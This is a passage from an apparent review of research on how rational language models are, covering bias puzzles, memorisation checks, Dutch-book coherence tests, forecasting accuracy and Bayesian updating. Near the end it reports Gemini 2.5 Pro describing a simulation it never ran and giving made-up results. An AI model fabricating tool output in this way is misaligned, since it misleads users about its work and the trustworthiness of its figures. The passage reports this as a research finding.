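Alsagheer and colleagues also report that models such as ChatGPT-4 often gave different answers to an identical question. They treat this as a deep instability because it happened under "deterministic conditions". But they queried the models with default settings, which normally include random sampling of words, so some variation is expected. This variation matters to anyone who uses those settings, but it does not show that the models would be unstable without random sampling. The same group has studied repetition separately.

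### Better puzzle scores in larger and newer models

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, had already given seven models from 2023 or earlier twelve such tasks, ten times each, and judged the reasoning as well as the final answer. GPT-4 was right with sound reasoning in 69.2% of its answers and right despite faulty reasoning in another 11.7%. For Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, the figures were 35.8% and 23.3%, so about two in five of its correct answers had faulty reasoning. An exam that marks only the chosen option would have given all of Bard's correct answers full credit. Bard also gave a wrong answer after reasoning correctly. On a version of the card task with letters and postage stamps, it explained why two letters needed checking but then named only one in its answer.

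Most of the models' mistakes were not typical human errors. GPT-3.5 gave the typical human error more often than any other model, in 21.7% of its answers, but it made other kinds of error about twice as often. These other errors were miscalculations, false statements and arguments that contradicted themselves. Psychologists designed the classic puzzles to catch human errors, so a model could avoid all of those and still reason badly in ways the puzzles don't test.

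Since then, scores have risen a lot. Zhou and colleagues gave more recent models a set of tests that included the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake, when did it cover half the lake? The tempting answer is day 24, but the right one is day 47. People get 21% of these questions right on average, while GPT-4o and the five other models in the comparison got every one right.

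That comparison is part of a wider benchmark that Zhou and colleagues released in September 2025. It covers six fields, from psychology to game theory, and scores each ability from 0 to 1. In the cognitive science part, people averaged 0.58, GPT-4o 0.68 and OpenAI's o1 0.77. OpenAI's o1 is a reasoning model, meaning its developers trained it to write out intermediate steps at length before answering. This training did not always help. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 0.75, slightly below the 0.79 scored by the company's non-reasoning model, V3.

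Larger models were generally more rational across the benchmark, though the sizes of most commercial models are estimates. Larger models also tend to be newer and to have been trained differently, so size may not explain the difference. The good results did not extend to games against other players, where most models, including GPT-4, scored below the human average of 0.72. Only Google's text-bison, at 0.78, beat it.

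Some of the scores come from questionnaires in which a model describes itself. The self-reflection score, for instance, depends on how strongly the model agrees with statements such as "I frequently examine my feelings". Such answers are weak evidence even in people, who may judge themselves too kindly. A model can give them by imitating how people describe themselves, or because its developers trained it to present itself in a certain way. GPT-4o scored 0.86 for rationality based on its answers about its thinking style, well above the human score of 0.60, but it solved only one in three of the abstract card problems.

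The models still outscore people in cognitive science when the five self-rated questionnaires are left out. Averaging only the other twelve scores raises o1 to about 0.80, leaves GPT-4o at 0.68 and lowers people to 0.56. Several of these twelve tests have only a few questions, so small differences between the models mean little.

The benefit of size also depends on the kind of rationality. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave classic psychology questions to twelve models from 2024 or earlier. Ten questions tested beliefs and had right answers that follow from the laws of probability. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. On six questions about preferences, however, the more advanced models more often gave the answers that most people give, which are irrational under expected utility theory.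 Claude 3 Opus gave four such answers and the older Claude 2 gave one. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback teaches models human preferences as well as helpfulness. Combining the results into a single rationality score would hide both trends.

### Whether abilities rise together

Much larger studies support the positive correlation in the small comparison above, although they use different tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard in July 2026. Across the 96 model versions with scores on all twelve of its benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.79. The benchmarks include tests of academic knowledge, coding, following instructions and paid office work. Zhu also cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, which found an average correlation of 0.73 across 591 models and twelve tests.

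Researchers often summarise such patterns with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that would explain why scores rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. The number of factors depends on the models, the tests and the statistical rules. An early study by Burnell and colleagues, described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found three factors in a sample of 29 models, and Zhu cites another study that found eight. Some pairs of tests may be almost unrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a hard general-knowledge test, though some of its correlations come from as few as five models.

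Test scores can correlate across models partly because newer models tend to do better on many tests. Zhu found that release date explained about half the variation in the dominant factor. Removing the effect of date reduced that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from about 75% to 60%. An earlier analysis by Kearns removed the effect of model size instead, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. General progress therefore explains part of the pattern, but models of similar age or size still differ in ways that affect their scores on many tests at once.

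None of Zhu's benchmarks is a rationality puzzle. Zhou and colleagues found mostly positive correlations between different fields of rationality, but their benchmark includes no professional exam. It is therefore plausible, though not well tested, that models with higher exam scores usually do better on puzzles too. If so, exam scores would help someone choose between an old model and a new one. They would be much less useful for choosing among the leading models, since the four that took the Japanese medical exam scored within two percentage points of one another. A correlation also doesn't show how good any model is. The model that scores highest in its group on both tests can still violate the norms of reasoning too often for a hospital to rely on it.

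In people, too, it is doubtful that a set of puzzles measures a single trait of rationality. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, studied this with a latent-variable approach, which reduces the effect of luck and wording on individual puzzles by estimating each underlying ability from what several tests have in common. Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2022) found only a weak common factor behind resistance to different biases, and skill with numbers and open-minded thinking explained most of it. Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov (2015) reported evidence against a single factor. If resistance to one bias is only loosely related to resistance to another, an average over four puzzles, like the one Alsagheer and colleagues used, is a poor measure of rationality, and its correlation with law scores is hard to interpret.

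### Memorised puzzles and new ones

Most of these puzzles are decades old, and many textbooks and websites explain them. The answers may appear many times in a model's training data, so a correct response may reflect memory rather than reasoning. Medical exams have the same problem, but examiners write new questions every year.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi counted how often models named a puzzle, as a sign that they had seen it in training. One puzzle was the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. GPT-4 named the problem in nine of ten attempts at the classic wording but never in a simplified version. People find simplified versions of such puzzles easier, but the models mostly did not, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that this is because the models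 had seen the classic wording in training. Recognising a puzzle was not enough to solve it, though. The smallest Llama 2 model named the Monty Hall problem in seven of ten attempts at the classic wording, yet only 2.5% of its answers across all the tasks were both correct and well argued. A model can also use a remembered answer without naming the puzzle, so not naming a puzzle does not prove that it is new to the model.

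Zhou and colleagues checked for memorised answers by changing names and numbers in three well-known tests. For example, John became "Mr. WERITO" and the lily pads took 24 days to cover the lake instead of 48. GPT-4o scored 0.882 on both versions, and the scores of the seven other models changed little. All the scores are multiples of 1/17, which suggests that the test had 17 questions and that no model's score changed by more than two questions. The models had therefore not simply memorised the original answers, such as "47 days". But a model that remembers the trick of going back one day from the end can still solve the new lily-pad question without working anything out.

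Abe and colleagues went further and wrote 160 new card problems. Half used arbitrary rules, such as "If the number is prime, then the letter is lowercase". The others used rules about duties, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", where one has to check the cards for spilled blood and for no gloves. Logically, the two kinds are the same. Without worked examples in the prompt, four reasoning models from 2025 got these results:

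| Model | Rules about duties | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5% | 40.0% |

These scores are far higher than people's on abstract cards, and well above the one in six expected from guessing pairs of cards at random, so the models do better than chance on new puzzles. But logic should work the same way whatever the subject, and a drop of 27 to 45 percentage points between problems of the same form is a clear failure of invariance, though people show the same difference. On the arbitrary rules, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B nearly always turned over the two right cards, and many of their errors came from turning over an extra one. Someone who reads "if" as "if and only if" would do that too, so part of the failure may come from how the models interpreted the rule.

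Another part of the gap comes from how the models handle the word "not". Abe and colleagues included rules with a negation, such as "If the number is prime, then the letter is not lowercase". The letter card that could break this rule is a lowercase one, which is named in the rule. On duty rules with this form, gpt-oss-20b picked the right card 95% of the time. When the rule had no "not" and the right card was not named in it, the figure fell to 55%. The model apparently tended to choose cards that matched words in the rule, as people do, and this sometimes gave the right answer by chance. All four models are open, meaning anyone can download and run them. They are also smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the gap may be narrower in those.

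A test without an answer key avoids both memorised answers and disputed ones. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) uses 30 management scenarios from an existing benchmark, each in two versions that differ only in a detail irrelevant to the decision, such as a number unrelated to the estimate or a description in terms of losses instead of gains. Models choose a point on a scale, and the study measures how far their choice moves between versions. A model that ignores the irrelevant detail should choose the same point both times, whichever point that is. The scenarios cover six biases, with only five scenarios for each. The seven models tested come from four families and include versions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

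Reasoning models were no less affected than comparable models that answered without extended reasoning. Their average shift was 0.031 larger, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible shift, and this difference could be due to chance. Within each model, longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the shift either. However, the experiment mostly tested short reasoning. With reasoning enabled, GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, whatever limit Kraishan set, and Claude used about 620 at most.

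Only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. For four of the other biases, the answers of all seven models tended to shift the opposite way, but with so few scenarios this was statistically reliable only for framing, the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. Perhaps the models recognised the kind of scenario and overcorrected. That would still be a failure of invariance, although a test for typical human errors would count it as a success. Telling the models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested it, but five are too few to rule out chance.

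These results seem to conflict with the evidence that models follow Bayes' rule and the axioms of expected utility better when they reason at length. The tasks may explain the difference. When a problem states the probabilities, a model can calculate the answer, and each extra step can bring it closer. Many professional judgements, such as a manager's decision about whether to continue a troubled project, can't be calculated this way, and a model can write a long argument that starts from the irrelevant detail without checking whether it matters.

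## Tests of whether stated probabilities agree with one another

We can check a model's probabilities against one another without knowing the outcomes. If a model gives a stock a 40% chance of a small fall tomorrow, a 38% chance of a small rise and an 82% chance of one or the other, the three numbers cannot all be right, because the first two add up to 78%. The most thorough test of this kind treats the probabilities as prices for bets and calculates how much money a bettor could be certain of winning from the model.

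The researcher chooses events with known logical relationships, such as different ranges for tomorrow's return, and asks the model for each one's probability in a separate chat. Each probability becomes the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and a bettor may buy or sell any ticket at that price. A computer searches for the combination of trades that earns the bettor the most in the worst outcome. If even the worst outcome leaves a profit, the combination is a Dutch book.

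*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) examines an unusually incoherent set of answers about a stock's return on the next trading day. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between zero and one standard deviation below zero, 0.3833 to a return between zero and one standard deviation above, and 0.8167 to a return anywhere in those two ranges. (The standard deviation measures how much the stock's return usually varies from day to day.) The probabilities for the two separate ranges add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the probability the model gave to the combined range.

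A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each part for a total of $0.2611 and sell a third of a ticket on the whole for $0.2722. If the return lands in either range, the bettor collects a third of a dollar on one part and pays out the same amount on the whole. If it lands anywhere else, no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps $0.0111, or about 1.1 cents per dollar of the tickets' total face value.

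With 14 events, nobody could find the best combination by eye. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model states for event i, and let bᵢ be the number of tickets on it that the bettor buys (negative if the bettor sells). Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. Then:

guaranteed profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome j, the minimum over outcomes gives the profit in the bettor's worst outcome, and the maximum is taken over combinations of bets. The limit on the total stake keeps the bettor from raising the profit just by betting more. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, finds the exact answer.

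The test rests on de Finetti's coherence theorem, which Andrews states for any finite list of events. No Dutch book exists against a set of stated probabilities if and only if a single probability distribution over the outcomes fits all of them. If such a distribution exists, every ticket costs what it pays on average under that distribution, so no combination of tickets can win in every outcome. Conversely, when the computer finds no sure profit, some distribution fits all the answers, so no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent.

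Apart from betting, the guaranteed profit is also the smallest limit on the change to any one probability that still allows the whole set to be made coherent. In the example, raising each part by a third of 0.0334 and lowering the whole by the same amount closes the gap. A profit of 0.2 therefore means that at least one of the model's probabilities must change by 20 percentage points or more to make the set coherent.

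### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 "stock-days". For each stock-day, they showed a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not the company's name. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked the model for the probability, to four decimal places, that the return would fall within each of the 14 possible combinations of one, two or three ranges. Across all their experiments, the researchers collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

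| Measure | Lowest model | Highest model | Pairs of models that clearly differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed profit per dollar staked | 0.0021 | 0.1994 | 101 of 105 |
| Brier score | 0.1966 | 0.2157 | 32 of 105 |

GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025, was the most coherent model, ahead of newer commercial ones. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent. Even GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities allowed a sure profit of at least 0.1 cents per dollar on 48 of the 100 stock-days, and at least 1 cent on six of them. Rounding to four decimals could account for only 0.005 cents per dollar.

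Incoherence varied about a hundredfold, while the highest Brier score was only a tenth above the lowest. The contrast is partly due to the scales. A coherent model has a profit of exactly zero, but no one can get a Brier score near zero for tomorrow's stock returns. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only the curve would score about 0.205 on these 14 events, near the middle of the models' range. Also, the increase in Brier score that incoherence guarantees grows with the square of the incoherence, so even a profit of 0.2 guarantees an increase of only about 0.003 in the average score. The counts of pairs are a fairer comparison, and they also show that the models differ more clearly in coherence than in accuracy.

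The more coherent models also tended to forecast better, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. Part of this agreement may come from memory, because several models finished training after the dates in the test, and a model that remembered the actual returns would be both more accurate and more coherent. Someone choosing between two models with nearly equal Brier scores would still learn a lot from the test, since one might contradict itself far more than the other.

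The test also works where nobody can measure accuracy yet. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for one-day returns two, five and ten years after the original date, the guaranteed profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the profit for next-day returns.

### What changed one model's incoherence

The remaining experiments used GPT-OSS-120B and changed one feature of the questions at a time. Linking events made the model's answers less coherent. In one experiment, the model received the histories of two stocks and also gave probabilities for 16 joint events, such as both stocks falling sharply. Adding the joint events raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024, more than the model's average on the original questions.

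Some increase is unavoidable, because extra prices can only give the bettor more opportunities. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of equal size, each with four events about one stock and four joint events. In the linked sets, the joint events were stock A falling sharply while stock B landed in each of its four ranges, so together they added up exactly to the single event of stock A falling sharply. In the other sets, the joint events did not add up to any single event. The guaranteed profit was higher in the linked sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and by 0.0021 for two days of one stock. The answers in the linked sets have to satisfy one more equation, and the model's answers often did not.

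Adding a short, irrelevant note from the person asking for the forecast had a larger effect, in some cases raising incoherence tenfold. The two most harmful notes were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of around 70%. Mentions of a phone battery at 70% and of a morning coffee also raised incoherence significantly.

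A customer's optimism might conceivably be evidence about a stock, but even then the probabilities should change together so that they remain coherent. The effect of the 70% note is easier to explain, because the note accompanied every question, including those about opposite events. If a model would otherwise give 30% and 70% for two opposite events, and the note moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%, the answers become 34% and 70%, which add up to 104%.

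Incoherence fell when the prompt included a count of how often past returns had landed in each range. It rose sharply when the prompt instead told the model to count the returns itself, use the proportions as a starting point and then apply its judgement. Adding a recent headline about the company also raised it. Giving a model more context, such as a patient's full record, may therefore make its probabilities less coherent, though nobody has shown that this result carries over to medicine.

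The most effective change was to ask all 14 questions in one prompt, which reduced the incoherence almost to the level of rounding. Asking about an event and its opposite together also reduced it, but asking about pairs of less closely related events increased it. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently produce coherent probabilities when related questions are in the same prompt. The individual estimates aren't necessarily better, because a model with access to its other answers can make them add up by arithmetic alone. People also rarely ask a model 14 related questions at once. Filbry and colleagues make the same comparison between separate chats and a single chat, using questions about real future events.

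Averaging several answers to the same question, a common remedy for unreliable models, helped only a little. GPT-OSS-120B gave the identical answer in all five attempts 95% of the time, so there was little random variation to average out. A model can therefore repeat its answers almost perfectly and still give probabilities that contradict one another. If a doctor asks five times for the chance that a patient is ill and gets 12% each time, the doctor cannot assume that the model will say 88% when asked for the chance that the patient is healthy.

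These experiments cover one kind of financial forecast, and all but the comparison of 15 models use the same model. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that the models might rank differently under other prompts. They also say they measure only the models' responses, which may not correspond to beliefs. Contradictory numbers can mislead a user whether or not they reflect beliefs.

### Tests of single rules

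Earlier tests checked particular rules of probability instead of searching for every possible contradiction, and their results depended heavily on which rules they checked. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 to judge probabilities for 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. On average, the models' answers passed some of these tests and failed others, in the same pattern as people's answers.

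Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with a model of human judgement in which every estimate shifts towards 50%. Suppose each answer moves a fifth of the way there, so that it equals 0.8 times the underlying probability plus 0.1. Two of the sums then come out as follows:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1

The underlying probabilities cancel in both cases, but the added tenths cancel only in the first. A researcher who checked only the first case would find no average violation, even though nearly every answer was biased. A rival theory, in which random noise disturbs people's estimates, predicts much the same pattern, and the data were not enough to tell the two theories apart. The larger models came closer to zero than the smaller ones, but none was fully coherent.

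Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether models' probabilities followed ten consistency rules, using questions about real events such as elections and business news. They asked each question separately and counted a violation when the answers were at least as incoherent as giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation. Answers from o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, violated the negation rule in 58% of cases on questions from forecasting websites and in 52% on questions written from news articles.

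Paleka and colleagues' measure also imagines a bettor, but one who trades in a market that penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. Giving 89% to a claim and 1% to its negation is a discrepancy of 10 percentage points, as is giving them 50% and 60%. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives a profit of 0.05 in both cases, while Paleka and colleagues' gives about 0.057 for the first pair and 0.010 for the second. Their measure seems more suitable for rare but serious illnesses, where a doctor may care far more about the difference between 1% and 11% than between 50% and 60%.

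Because the real events had already happened by the time of the study, though after the models' training, Paleka and colleagues could also compare incoherence with accuracy. The table gives correlations across models with the Brier score, so a positive number means that less coherent models forecast worse:

| Measure | Forecasting-website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
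| A claim and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" stays within the limits that A and B set | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on college-level exam questions | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Consistency with the rule about conditional probabilities predicted forecasting accuracy well on both sets of questions, and better than exam results did. Consistency with the rule about negations was an unreliable predictor. However, the comparison includes only a small set of models from 2024, and the best of ten rules will seem predictive partly by luck. As Paleka and colleagues note, consistency and forecasting may also improve together because better models are better at everything.

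They tried to make forecasts more accurate by making them more coherent, but accuracy did not reliably improve. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini a question along with logically related ones, adjusted the answers until they agreed, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. The forecasts became more coherent on the rules that the program enforced, but not reliably on other rules. This is compatible with the dominance result, which guarantees only a better total score over all the questions together. The answer to the original question can get worse while the total improves.

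High confidence can also make a model look coherent. Dragonevskiy found almost no incoherence in some tests of a 7-billion-parameter model, but the model was nearly certain of most of its answers, whether or not that confidence was justified.

### The newest models and persistent contradictions

Potash (2026) measured both coherence and accuracy in seven models in *Latent Coherence*, most of them newer than any that Andrews and Sarkar tested. The test uses the law of total probability. Suppose a model reads a report from a news source and the source's record. In separate chats, it gives a 60% probability that the source is careful, a 90% probability that the report's claim is true if the source is careful, and a 50% probability that it is true if the source is careless. The probability that the claim is true should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. Potash compared this figure with the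 probability the model gave when asked directly whether the claim is true.

The table gives the gap between the two and the error of the direct answer in log-odds, a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. The persistent gap is an estimate of the gap that remains after removing the variation between three wordings of the same question. It gives large gaps more weight than the average does, so models can be compared within either column, but the two columns cannot be compared with each other.

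| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Error of direct answer | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

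GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 contradicted themselves by less than two percentage points on average. Nearly all the models' answers also passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. These results are much better than o1-mini's, but Potash supplied all the relevant evidence in the prompt, while Paleka and colleagues asked about future real-world events.

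Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence, either between models or when the same model reasoned for longer about one wording than another. All seven models reasoned before answering, so the study did not measure their coherence without reasoning.

The models were almost perfectly coherent on invented problems that stated every number, because those only require calculation. They did worst on made-up claims with several connected parts when the prompt described the evidence only in words such as "usually". The average gap was then 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Most of the models did well when a faulty machine's symptoms were described in words, so verbal descriptions alone were not the main difficulty.

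Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but apparently for different reasons. GLM's contradictions changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would mostly remove them. More of Gemini's stayed the same whatever the wording, and asking again would not remove those. The estimates are rough, with overlapping margins of error, and come from a single-author preprint. Still, a hospital could reword its own questions to find out whether averaging would help.

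Paleka and colleagues, like Andrews and Sarkar, compared models with one another, which is useful when choosing one. Potash also compared each model's direct answers with figures calculated from its other answers, which could help a user decide which answers to trust. When the gap between the two was large, the direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when the gap was small. Part of this difference is automatic, since two conflicting answers can't both be right. A user also can't assume that the calculated figure is better, because it was usually more accurate for Gemini but less accurate for Haiku. A small gap doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since the average error was still between 0.21 and 0.41, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

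### Forecasting accuracy in late 2026

AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people. They are usually compared with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier Forecasting Research Institute update on the ForecastBench test, reported Brier scores of 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, several systems' results were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The best system, Cassi AI's, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

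The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the systems are therefore being compared with superforecasters' performance in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but the institute also says that its estimate becomes less reliable with time.

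The forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem by having professional forecasters and AI systems compete on the same questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public, for the first time in September 2026.

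Most of these winning systems do much more than put a question to a single model. Cassi AI's system searches for current information, splits the question into smaller ones and combines forecasts from several models. Andrews and Sarkar, Paleka and colleagues, and Potash tested models without such additions, so they did not measure how coherent the best forecasting systems are. A forecaster who works with one of the companies that build such systems writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the systems sometimes still misapply probability, as people do.

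A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such forecasts first among the challenges that remain now that AI systems match top forecasters on ordinary questions. They are hard to score because a forecast of what would follow a party's election victory cannot be checked if the party loses. Similarly, a doctor who asks how a patient would do with and without a drug will observe only one of the two outcomes.

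## Tests of whether models revise beliefs correctly on new evidence

When a lab result comes back, a doctor has to revise the probability of each diagnosis, but the exact size of the change is uncertain because nobody knows the true probabilities for a real patient. To test how well a model revises its beliefs, researchers therefore invent problems whose probabilities they know. They give the model a starting probability for each hypothesis (the prior) and some evidence, ask for its new probabilities, and compare these with those given by Bayes' rule (the posterior).

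Filbry and colleagues, for example, made up four proteins, Xylocorein, Thalassogen, Nebulase and Cryovitin. They told Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, how a made-up property varies within each protein. A sample was equally likely to be any of the four, and its reading was −1.47. That reading is about 29 times as likely from Xylocorein as from Nebulase, and almost impossible from the other two. Bayes' rule therefore gives Xylocorein a probability of 29/30, or 96.7%, and Nebulase 3.3%. Without writing out its reasoning, Gemma answered 64.3% and 35.7%.

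The usual measure of the distance between two such answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(θ) × ln [ p(θ) / q(θ) ]

Here p(θ) is the correct probability of hypothesis θ and q(θ) is the model's. The sum of p(θ) × ln(p(θ)/q(θ)) over all hypotheses is zero only if the model's probabilities are all correct. For Gemma's answer, it is 0.967 × ln(0.967/0.643) + 0.033 × ln(0.033/0.357), or about 0.32.

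Swapping p and q would give a different number. Putting the correct distribution first penalizes a model most for giving almost no probability to a hypothesis that is still plausible. Filbry and colleagues chose this order because they consider that mistake worse than being slow to drop a false hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a hypothesis with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever evidence comes later.

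If there is no agreed prior, researchers can use the model's own. *BASIL* (2025), a method for studying how far models defer to users, asks a model for its prior, calculates the posterior that follows from it, and compares this with the model's stated posterior. This kind of test can detect inconsistencies between a model's prior and posterior, but a model with a badly wrong prior can still pass.

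### Guessing animals and identifying proteins

Filbry and colleagues first tested whether models follow three basic rules of probability: two descriptions of the same event get the same probability, no event is more probable than a broader one, and the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. They tested each rule on ten scenarios about real future events. When they asked each question in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in over half the scenarios. When they asked the related questions in one chat, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, much as in Andrews and Sarkar's stock-market test. Even a tiny discrepancy counts as a violation, so these rates do not show how serious the contradictions were.

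The main experiments took place within single chats, where the models' probabilities could reasonably count as coherent. One, a version of Twenty Questions, tested whether a model's overall judgement follows from its estimates for individual answers. The model tried to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions, and after each answer it rated how well every animal on its list fit all the answers so far. No official source gives the probability that the answer to "Does it swim?" is yes for a dog, so the researchers used the model's own estimate for each separate answer and combined the estimates by Bayes' rule. If the model gives a dog 0.5 for one answer and 0.2 for another, the dog's combined weight should be 0.1, before all the weights are scaled to add up to 1.

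The other task, ProteinWorld, extended the protein example to eight proteins and six possible experiments. Because the names and numbers were new, the models could not have memorised the answers. A model chose an experiment, saw the result and revised its probabilities, up to six times. An ideal reasoner, a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly, played the same game and chose its own experiments. Filbry and colleagues then compared the probability that the model and the ideal reasoner had each placed on the true protein, since poor updating can also lead a model to choose less useful experiments.

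Without written reasoning, all five models tested fell at least 30 percentage points behind the ideal reasoner on both tasks, and the weaker ones ended close to 0% on the animal task. On the protein task, the newer models often picked the most likely candidate but gave it the wrong probability, as Gemma did with Xylocorein.

Three of the models could also reason at length before answering, which nearly eliminated their errors on the protein task. Gemma matched the ideal reasoner throughout, and in the example above it gave exactly 96.7% and 3.3%. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors or answers cut short when a model reached its reasoning limit. The models often wasted thousands of tokens rechecking correct answers. Reasoning helped less with the animals, where the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, although Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

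### Results of a simulation that never ran

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the proteins' properties depend on one another and the experiments are noisy. No simple formula gives the posterior, so one has to estimate it by simulation, averaging over many random samples. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation without a hint. It could not run code, but it described a simulation as if running one and reported made-up results.

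The table shows its answers to one problem under three conditions. The last row is calculated from the rounded probabilities, with zeros replaced by one in a million, as in the study.

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 14.8% |
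| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0.0% | 26.6% |
| KL divergence | 0 | about 1.1 | about 4.9 | almost 0 |

When Filbry and colleagues told Gemini not to simulate, it worked by hand and often used a property's average instead of its full range of values. As a result, it ruled out two proteins that should have kept a combined probability of 42%. This answer was its worst by KL divergence, but it ranked the right protein as most likely, unlike the answer based on the imaginary simulation.

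When Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct program, ran it with a million samples per protein and came very close to the correct probabilities. It also matched the ideal reasoner across the whole hard task. Gemma noticed that it could not run code and went straight to an approximation instead of inventing output. But a user who sees only the final 84.7% cannot tell that no simulation took place, so anyone who relies on a model for calculations like this needs to check that the program ran.

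### Larger models update more like Bayesians

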